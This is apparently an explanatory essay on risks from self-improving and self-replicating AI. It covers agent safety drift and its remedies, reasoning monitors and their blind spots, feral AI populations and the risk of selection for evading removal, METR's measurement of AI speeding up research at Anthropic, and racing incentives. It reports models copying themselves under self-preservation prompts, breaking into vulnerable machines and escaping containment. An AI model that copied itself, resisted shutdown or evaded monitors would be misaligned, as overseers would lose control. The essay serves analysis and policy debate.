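| Retesting old versions of a program under current conditions | Passed the tests then in use | 22 of 48 unsafe | 0 of 48 |

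The first three remedies, all from Shao and colleagues, only add instructions. Each recovered about a quarter of what the agent had lost. Extra safety training raised the share of safe answers from a model that had trained itself only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Zhao and colleagues found that storing memories of refusals made agents safer but also made them refuse harmless tasks.

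Checking the agent's saved skills worked much better. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmful tasks and let them save what they learned as reusable skills. In 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method, the agent later behaved harmfully on innocent tasks. Their remedy, SafeEvolve, examines each skill when the agent saves it, deletes or narrows the unsafe steps, and retires skills that keep leading to harm. It cut harm by about four-fifths but made agents somewhat less useful on later tasks. A gentler version cut harm by 16 percentage points and kept usefulness within 1.3 points of the original.

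Das and colleagues instead monitored the agent's written reasoning. Their monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs from Kimi K2.5 and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 55% of harmful outputs when the agent had changed its tools, because a faulty tool can do harm without any sign of trouble in the reasoning. The monitor also needs access to that reasoning, which some companies hide.

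The most complete recovery came from changing which version runs. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, every affected archive contained a correct alternative, but the unsafe programs stayed in use because the system ranked versions by old test scores. Updating the scores removed all 22 unsafe programs from use, although tests the system had never seen still found 3 unsafe programs among the 48. The system also kept running the current version when every new version failed its tests, even if the current one had failed too. Returning to the original program restored safety in all 14 such cases.

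In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used two methods that maintained safety while keeping the improvements. One tested every version fully, and the other went back to an earlier version that passed current tests. Both ended with fully correct programs that cost, on average, over 43% less to run, excluding the cost of testing. But these methods need a working earlier version, tests that can recognise the failure, and continued control over which version runs.

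## Copying and competition without human choice

The remedies that worked best on drifting agents required someone to control which version ran. In the ecosystem scenario, nobody has that control, and AI systems that copy themselves compete for computers to run on. In a summary that Quillette reprints, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems that went feral in this way "could pose a grave danger to human societies".

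Müller and colleagues write that selfish replication without human control "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation". They think the point where AI can keep evolving towards greater complexity may matter more than the point where it matches human intelligence. Part of their evidence is a computer simulation from the early 1990s.

### Parasites in Tierra

The ecologist Tom Ray created Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory held small programs that did nothing but copy themselves. The programs competed for processor time and memory, which Ray compares in *Synthetic Life* (1993) to an organism's energy and the material it is made of. Random errors changed a 0 to a 1 or the reverse, so copies varied. When memory filled up, a function called the reaper deleted old or defective programs to make room. Ray set no task and gave no scores, so a program's success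 depended only on how well it copied itself and avoided deletion.

Ray reports that tens of thousands of kinds of self-copying program evolved from a single ancestor, in hundreds of sizes. Some were parasites, which had lost the code for copying and used a neighbour's instead. They were shorter, so they needed less memory and less time to copy. Other programs then evolved immunity to the parasites, and new parasites evolved that got round it. Hyper-parasites also evolved and exploited the parasites. The parasites could not take over completely, because without hosts they had no copying code to use.

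Nobody had specified any of this, and the programs had no intelligence. But programs in Tierra succeeded only by copying themselves, whereas an AI customer-service agent also has to satisfy somebody who can switch it off. Tierra is therefore a good guide to AI systems only if they stop depending on people in this way.

Tierra's programs could not escape because they were written in a machine language that no real computer uses. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported in 1992 that outside the simulation they were as harmless as a text file. Ray had a second reason for inventing the language. He explains that real machine code is brittle, so almost any random change stops a program from working. Tierra's language tolerated such changes much better, which made evolution possible.

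Language-model agents lack this protection. Many of the differences between them are in plain-language instructions, which usually still work after rewording, and the agents run on ordinary computers. People have to contain them with security measures and restricted permissions, which can fail.

### What a feral population would need

A self-sustaining population would need to copy itself, find computing resources, pass on variations and survive people's attempts to remove it.

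Researchers have already observed language-model systems copying themselves in the two studies that Müller and colleagues cite in their July reply. The reply describes one case as happening "without explicit prompting", which is somewhat overstated. According to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026), 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given prompts like "prevent yourself from being killed". In the other study, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, researchers told models to replicate, and the models broke into computers that had been made deliberately vulnerable. These results are good evidence that models can copy themselves but weak evidence that they would do so unasked.

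Copying can lead to evolution only if the copies vary. If a system makes a million identical copies of itself, selection has nothing to act on. The researchers tested whether systems could make working copies, not whether some variants spread more than others.

Computing resources are a bigger obstacle, especially for the most capable models. Experts told Live Science that these models need too much hardware to spread like a small computer worm, and that moving such large files would attract attention. Smaller models need less hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic suggesting that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on household devices, though perhaps slowly. The tests were simplified. Critics object that the controlling model ran elsewhere, according to The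 Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). If so, people could stop such a population by shutting down the one model it depended on.

Agents might also get resources from people. *OpenLife* (2026) describes six language-model agents whose purpose was to keep themselves running. Every call to the model used part of an agent's energy budget, and running out counted as death. The agents responded by saving, waiting and changing strategy. But people created their accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents requested, so the agents were far from supporting themselves.

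Inherited variation is common among AI agents, but mostly in experiments such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and the arithmetic market, where people or their programs do the copying. A feral population would have to combine inherited variation with copying itself, which would take little ingenuity if each copy collected its own notes and passed them on to its successors.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, point out that a population grows only if it adds members faster than it loses them. Suppose each member tries to add others once per round, succeeds 10% of the time, and adds two with each success. The population then gains 20% per round, so it shrinks by 5% if people remove 25% of it per round and grows by 5% if they remove only 15%.

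Cooperation complicates this, because a large group may succeed where a small one fails. In an example from Crawley and Tanaka, a population needs a 20% success rate to avoid shrinking. A group of 16 agents succeeds only 10% of the time, so it dies out. The success rate rises slowly with group size and reaches 20% at about 463 agents. Above that number the population grows, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this the strong Allee effect. An earlier paper on evolving machines, *Robot Evolution* (2021), similarly argued that robots with only animal-level intelligence could do serious harm if there were enough of them and they cooperated, as ants and wasps do.

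Crawley and Tanaka chose these numbers to illustrate the theory, and nobody knows whether real agents have such a threshold. Their model also makes growth more likely by assuming that resources never run short and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one.

Nobody has yet observed all four conditions together outside a laboratory. Sourbut (2026) writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems have already broken out of the environments meant to contain them and hacked into other people's systems, but that full escape is still hypothetical, though it may be near.

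### How removal can breed resistance

If a feral population did appear, people would try to delete it, but Müller and colleagues warn that this could backfire. In a passage Boudry quotes, they argue that any control that is not completely effective will select for the ability to evade it, much as widespread antibiotic use has produced resistant bacteria.

Suppose a system has 10,000 copies, and 100 of them have an inherited quirk that makes a detection tool more likely to miss them. Each sweep removes 95% of the ordinary copies but only 50% of the quirky ones.

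| After sweep | Copies left | Share with the quirk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 545 | 9% |
| 2 | 50 | 50% |
| 3 | 14 | 91% |

If the survivors grow back to 10,000 in the same proportions, the tool that removed 95% of copies in the first sweep will remove only 54% in the next. The quirk could have arisen by accident rather than as a defence, and helped only once people started looking for copies.

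Imperfect control of reproduction can still succeed, although the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research states as a general rule that any attempt at control selects most strongly for escape unless it is perfect. Smallpox vaccination never reached everyone, yet the virus died out because it no longer reached enough new people. In the table, only 14 copies remain after three sweeps, and a fourth and fifth would probably leave three or four. Resistance becomes a problem only if the survivors have time to multiply. If AI populations have a threshold like the one in Crawley and Tanaka's model, removal doesn't have to reach every copy, because a population below the threshold dies out. But selection could lower the threshold if the survivors were better at adding new members.

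AI systems might also acquire resistance faster than bacteria do. Bacteria can't plan which resistance genes to pick up, but according to Müller and colleagues, as reported in Open Forum, a language model could work out what it needs to survive and then look for code that provides it.

### Malware and its defenders

Boudry accepts much of this. He thinks AI systems will probably go feral at some point, by accident or through deliberate release, and that removing every copy would be very hard. But he expects a long contest that neither side wins permanently, as with computer viruses. Some viruses change their own code to avoid detection, yet defenders have always updated their software long before every computer was infected. He argues that the contest with viruses has produced no truly catastrophic outcome in several decades.

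Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from cyberattacks at trillions of dollars a year but considers it largely manageable, partly because defenders often find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use them. If feral AI caused problems on a similar scale, it would be a serious and lasting nuisance but would not end civilisation.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because people write most new malware. Its history is therefore mainly a contest between two groups of programmers. That is reassuring in one respect, since defenders have coped with intelligent opponents and not just random mutations. But human criminals need time to write new versions, can go to prison, and have little to gain from destroying the economy they steal from. An AI population that redesigned itself would have none of these limits. Zhou and Freeman also note that an AI replicator, unlike ordinary malware,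 could adapt to unfamiliar devices by itself.

Boudry adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. He acknowledges that early humans were an exception, since they helped to exterminate several species of large animal. But he argues that those animals were far less intelligent than humans, whereas feral AI systems would face docile AI systems working for people, which he expects defenders to use to hunt them down.

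The defending systems could use large data centres openly, receive regular repairs and share what they learned, while feral systems would have to hide and use whatever computers they could get. How much these advantages help depends on whether the defenders are as capable as the systems they are hunting and as well behaved as they seem. If both sides descended from the same model, they might also share weaknesses. Parasites spare their hosts partly because they need them, but Müller and colleagues are more worried about competitors, since AI systems and people use some of the same resources, such as electricity.

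A reader pointed out in a comment on Boudry's essay that feral dogs descend from tame ones and keep many of their traits, so they are not simply wolves again. Likewise, an AI system that escaped by accident would start with the habits its developers gave it. That might give people more time to respond, but selection could erode those habits, and anyone who released a system deliberately could remove them first.

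### The "Wuhan moment"

In their April article, Müller and colleagues wrote that AI might be close to a "Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions", referring to the city where COVID-19 first appeared. Boudry calls this overblown. The virus came from a lineage that had evolved in bats and other animals for a very long time, under constant selection for spreading between hosts. Even if it leaked from a laboratory, he says, it was only a few mutations away from a virus that was already spreading in the wild. AI systems, by contrast, have always been under human control. Boudry concludes that the comparison weakens Müller and colleagues' case, because it implies that dangerous replicators take ages of wild evolution to develop.

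Müller and colleagues reply that he misread them. They agree that the virus evolved in an ecosystem scenario before it infected people, and that AI may be only at the first steps. They intended the comparison to show that scientists already knew how new animal diseases could reach people, and that stricter regulation could have restricted those routes before the pandemic.

This makes the comparison easier to defend but less alarming. Knowing how a disaster could happen is a reason to prepare for it, but Boudry is right that the comparison offers no evidence that AI is close to such a moment.

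However, his own argument has a gap, because a replicator needs a long evolutionary history only if nobody can design it. Ackley (2000) mentions the Melissa virus, which invaded over 80,000 computers without millions of years of evolution because a person wrote it. A person could likewise build an AI system that copies itself, and evolution would only have to improve it.

### Controlling reproduction

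Müller and colleagues want to prevent such a population from arising, above all by keeping the reproduction of AI systems under complete, central human control. They also propose treating variants of a model as genetic material and changing selection pressures so that deception is a disadvantage.

The argument about antibiotics helps explain the call to act early. Before any system reproduces on its own, restrictions can't select for resistant systems, because there is no uncontrolled population to select from. Once such a population exists, every incomplete measure risks favoring the systems that can resist it.

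Complete control over all copying would be very hard, since people already have copies of many open models and can modify them privately. Both sides support a ban on agents that copy themselves, but that is a much narrower measure. Boudry adds that people must prevent the conditions in which AI could go feral.

Rana and Singh, whose July 2026 letter proposed the five-property check for whether a system can evolve, argue that existing rules could miss the change from a single system to a population of lasting, modifiable agents, because those rules focus on what a model can do and how people intend to use it. They say regulators should also ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" To show why this is urgent, they cite Continual Harness, an agent that revises its instructions, skills and memory while it runs and can combine this with updates to the underlying model.

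Besides the lineage records and limits on self-deployment described earlier, developers would have to run agents in isolated environments, have the agents' riskiest actions logged independently, and test whether the agents still accept shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. They would have to specify the shutdown tests in advance, which would make a failure harder to explain away.

Most of these requirements, which Rana and Singh call thresholds, are prohibitions or duties, with no number that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk. Crawley and Tanaka suggest something closer to a measurement, in which developers would gradually increase the number of agents in controlled conditions, measure how the group's abilities grow, and estimate the size at which it could sustain itself. They would repeat this for every new generation of models, because more capable agents could sustain themselves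 in smaller groups. In their example, 16 agents tested together would die out, even though 500 of the same agents could multiply.

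## How much AI is speeding up AI research

Anyone who wants to test every new generation of models has to keep pace with the companies that make them. If AI systems do part of the research behind their successors, new generations could arrive faster and faster. But improvements get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones, which could cancel out this acceleration.

### When better software speeds up its own improvement

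A simple model from the economics of growth compares the two effects. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much a given amount of computing power can do. When S doubles, one chip does work that used to take two. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that research effort grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to

S^(a − b)

Here a is the return to research effort, and b is how quickly new ideas get harder to find as S grows. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. If b is 1, each doubling of S halves the speed that the same effort achieves.

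Progress accelerates if r = a/b is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, because each doubling of S takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that a is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 27 years |
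| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.7 years |

With r = 2, the formula produces infinitely many doublings in under 21 months. That can't happen, because there must be some limit to what a chip can do. Since r has to fall below 1 eventually, the model is useful for the early stages at most.

Researchers estimate r from how many times the efficiency of some kind of software doubled in the past when the effort going into it doubled once. The research group Epoch AI found that r was roughly 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed evidence of this kind in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Later that year Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. Progress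 would die out at the bottom of that range and accelerate rapidly at the top, so these estimates leave open which would happen.

The main objection is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The historical estimates come from periods when research staff and computing power grew together. If AI multiplies the researchers but not the chips, they will have to wait for computing time. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists often use to combine two inputs, research effort might be the square root of the product of labour and computing power. Quadrupling labour alone then only doubles research effort. Holding the chips fixed halves a, and therefore r, so an r of 1.2 becomes 0.6, which is too low for an explosion.

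One reply is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This works for small experiments, but some ideas have to be tried on models close to the size of the newest ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied four leading developers. They found that labour could easily replace computing power under one set of assumptions, but could hardly replace it if experiments must keep up with the size of the largest models.

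### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best public measurement of how much AI is speeding up AI research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff was based at Anthropic from August to October. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

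METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The public part of the evidence is mostly a trend in benchmark scores. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one scale, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores on this scale had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

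Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Recent internal models make that reading much harder to defend, and including them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025. It also reported that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could change soon.

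Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

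METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

### Why a factor of two matters

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises this as overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

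In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

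METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A measurement with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 can't reliably show whether a company is above or below 2, so 2 is an awkward threshold.

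### From faster models to faster researchers

Cotra reasons that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

Developers get better models from better software and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a month. If compute still contributes one, doubling the total from two units to four requires three from software, so software has to improve three times as fast. If software had originally contributed twice as much as compute, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

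Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Under the square-root formula, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Because the faster pace uses up easy ideas sooner, the labour has to keep growing to maintain it. Cotra's rough guess is that the speedup would currently take ten times as much labour, so AI would have to help as much as giving every researcher ten working days in each day. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because they would have to coordinate.

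The result is very sensitive to METR's figure. If progress were only 1.4 times as fast, the same steps without the last adjustment would give a labour speed-up of about threefold.

Surveys don't narrow the range of estimates. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people using AI tools typically thought the tools increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by a factor of three. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold increase from internal models. When Anthropic suggested that Mythos had made its staff four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speed-up in all of their work very unlikely. Researchers at METR and Redwood have since been surprised by how large the overall acceleration looks. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt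 of Redwood had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Code written and research done

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, up from about 80% of merged code in May. The 90% figure comes from the company's securities filing. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 金融界, reports that, according to the same filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If research sped up in proportion to code output, Anthropic's models would be improving far more than twice as fast.

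One reason they aren't is that coding is only part of the job. Suppose it takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it 45 times as fast. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the whole job becomes only 1.64 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise this to just 1.67. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives an example from Anthropic, where human code review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code.

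More lines of code may also mean that programs are longer or less useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called an earlier eightfold rise in lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

But code output is still some evidence of how much AI speeds up research. The example above assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, whereas people who can get code with little effort will choose projects that use more of it. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to the eightfold rise, assuming that each line was as good as before. Kwa (2026) found that coding agents more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers in all of them. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

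In September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much AI contributes to its research and development. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude leads 26% of this work on that index. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

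IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), another Chinese report, gives the details. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from July work records and internal messages and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely without people.

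The rise is too steep to be noise, but Claude may not be a reliable judge of its own contribution, and the index counts work without showing how much it matters. Cleaning a dataset and deciding what to train next are both research tasks, and an AI system could lead most tasks like the first while people still set the entire direction of research.

### Work that is hard to check

AI is already very good at research tasks with a clear score. Anthropic tests each new model by having it make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed by April 2026. On a smaller scale, the game theorist Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, used a single prompt to ask a publicly available AI system to train a language model from scratch, without telling it how.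 The system did so, and improved the model when asked. The resulting model was poor, partly because the system had so little computing power, but the system carried out every step without human help.

Models have done less well on work that requires judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, describes new tests that included more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can mark the answers, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was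 a good choice.

In the feedback model, AI does all the research, so better software means more research effort. If people still supply the judgement, better software mostly gives them more results to think about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes research assistance, which is well established, from a sustained process in which AI generates, tests and carries out one improvement after another with little human direction. METR's assessment is evidence of assistance on a very large scale, but it can't be used to estimate r, which would require knowing how the speed-up changes as the software improves.

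*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance. It says the existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to forecast where automated research will lead.

### Forecasts

Many forecasters changed their minds after METR's assessment, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made one of the largest changes. In August its most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company has reached this point, roughly, when it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect this to happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down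 a lot.

They estimate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then used several methods to project forward:

- Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to work on, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027.
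- Extending what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028.
- Their full model, restricted to cases that match a speed-up of 1.7 times in November, gives February 2027. It gives a later date if they also require a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

The dates are fairly close, but much of the data comes from one company, so a mistake in that data would shift several of the dates. The group's forecasting record is also mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. They now estimate that the speedup from AI is five months ahead of the scenario.

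In the same month, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecast the arrival of "Minimal AGI", his term for an AI that can do the kinds of mental work that people typically can. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gave much later dates. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
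|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Over 50%, provisionally 65%, before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
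| Forecasting Research Institute, median superforecaster | The same | 2047 |

Different milestones explain some of the disagreement. An AI could replace AI researchers or reach Legg's standard long before it beat nearly all judges, therapists and head teachers, and a single occupation where it fell short would delay the institute's milestone. But different milestones don't explain the gap with the second row, because beating top experts at virtually all tasks is about as demanding as the institute's milestone. The institute's panel also answered in April and May, before METR's assessment. But the panel's dates assume that the milestone arrives this century, and they would be even later without that assumption.

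The rest is a real disagreement, probably about how much the feedback will accelerate progress and how soon automation will spread from research to other work. METR's assessment is a good reason to expect AI research to be automated sooner than the panel's dates might suggest, but it is much weaker evidence about other occupations.

### Why developers keep going

Several of the people building these systems think they are dangerous. Conitzer uses simple games to work out why they might build them anyway.

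Two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A developer that starts gains a benefit of 1, but each start does expected damage d to both developers. (Conitzer calls this damage r, but it is unrelated to the r in the feedback model.) If the damage from two starts adds up, starting changes a developer's own payoff by 1 − d whatever the other does, so each does better by starting whenever d is below 1. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2d, which is less than the 0 they would get if neither started when d is above a half. So when d is between a half and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both developers start, even though both would be better off if neither did.

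If d is above 1, starting is a mistake because it hurts the developer more than it helps. Many people who worry about self-improving AI think the risk is far higher than that. Why would a developer who agreed with them start?

Conitzer answers that self-improving AI may be either safe or ruinous no matter who builds it, in which case a second attempt adds no risk. The table gives one developer's payoffs.

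| Who starts | Damage adds up, d = 0.75 | Damage adds up, d = 1.5 | Damage doesn't add up, d = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this developer | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only the rival | −0.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Both | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |

In the last column, a developer should start if its rival will, and otherwise hold back. Conitzer compares this with two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light one if they lived alone. But if one neighbour is going to light candles anyway, the house is already at risk, so the other might as well enjoy some too. Conitzer suspects that people get into this situation by habit, because they were used to lighting tiny candles and carried on when only large ones were available.

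With these payoffs, a developer may start even if it thinks its rival will probably hold back. If p is the chance that the rival starts, holding back has an average payoff of −pd, while starting yields 1 − d. Starting is then better whenever p is above (d − 1)/d, which is one in three for d = 1.5 and 90% for d = 10. Developers who think the risk is enormous should therefore need to be much more confident that a rival will start, before starting themselves, than developers who think it is smaller.

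This fits Anthropic's statement, reported by Tom's Hardware, that it would slow or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, because stopping alone would just change who leads. In the flammable-house game, verification helps because it lowers p. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement would also need penalties, because a developer gains by starting even if it knows that its rival has stopped.

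Unlike the developers in these games, real developers don't make just one yes-or-no decision, and they disagree about d. Conitzer's main point is that nobody understands the risks well enough to put a number on them.

### What six weeks buys

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would unilaterally postpone the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. The AI Futures Project modelled the effect in a December post and estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

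About 95% of the six-week delay disappears, leaving about two days, probably for two reasons. First, other companies carry on, and if one of them would have reached a dangerous capability first, Anthropic's delay doesn't change the date. Second, Anthropic's own research continues during the delay. If its software doubles in efficiency every six months, it is about 17% more efficient after six weeks, so when training starts, the same chips produce a better model than they would have on the original date.

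A pause that covered research and every major developer would save far more of the 42 days. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

The value of a delay also depends on what people can do with it. In October, Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by the safety organisation FAR.AI that tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. Some conditions were concrete, such as reducing weaknesses in computer security, and a company can make progress on those in six weeks. Others, such as a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI systems, would probably take much longer.

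## Whether selfish traits could spread that quickly

AI capability can rise quickly with few rounds of selection. On a capability index kept by Epoch AI, the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Developers could make the same yearly gain with two large releases or twelve small ones, and twelve releases would allow six times as many rounds of selection. The scores also don't measure whether new models are more selfish. How fast selfishness spreads depends on the length of a generation, the advantage the trait gives, and the share of successors that developers correct.

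### Three speeds of reproduction

The slowest kind of generation is the release of a new flagship model. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counted such releases from seven leading developers. The average gap between them fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in the first half of 2026, when the seven released 23 models. But the length of a generation is the gap between one developer's releases, because a new Google model descends mainly from Google's earlier models, not from competitors' latest releases. Each developer released a flagship about every 55 days on average. OpenAI was somewhat faster, going from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.5 in 11 weeks, with GPT-5.4 in between.

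An agent's instructions and tools can change within minutes, but if its owner looks at the results before keeping a new version, a reasonable guess is that each generation takes a day. The only figure available for unsupervised copying is Hendrycks's hypothetical thousand generations an hour.

The table gives the time, calculated with the odds formula, that a trait would take to spread from 1% of systems to half of them if nobody corrected it.

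| How systems reproduce | Length of a generation | 1% advantage | 10% advantage | 50% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a new flagship | 55 days | 70 years | 7 years | 20 months |
| An owner revises an agent's instructions or tools | 1 day | 15 months | 48 days | 11 days |
| Systems copy themselves unsupervised | 3.6 seconds | 28 minutes | 3 minutes | 41 seconds |

Generation length makes by far the largest difference. It varies by a factor of more than a million, whereas raising a trait's advantage from 1% to 50% shortens the time it takes to spread by a factor of about 40.

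However, the table's figures depend on a trait giving the same advantage per generation at every speed, which will often be false. Suppose flattery wins an assistant 10% more users over 55 days, because people need weeks to decide which assistant they like. If the owner revises the assistant daily, flattery gives an advantage of only about 0.17% per generation, and it still takes seven years to spread to half of all assistants. Hendrycks's rule that speed depends on the number of generations rather than clock time is true of programs that compete only to copy themselves, but not of products that spread only as fast as customers choose them.

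The formula also fits flagship models poorly because there are so few developers. If one of seven equally popular models has a selfish trait, the trait's share starts at 14%, not 1%. With a 10% advantage, the trait would reach half of all use in just under three years, but one company could reverse that spread at once by retraining its model.

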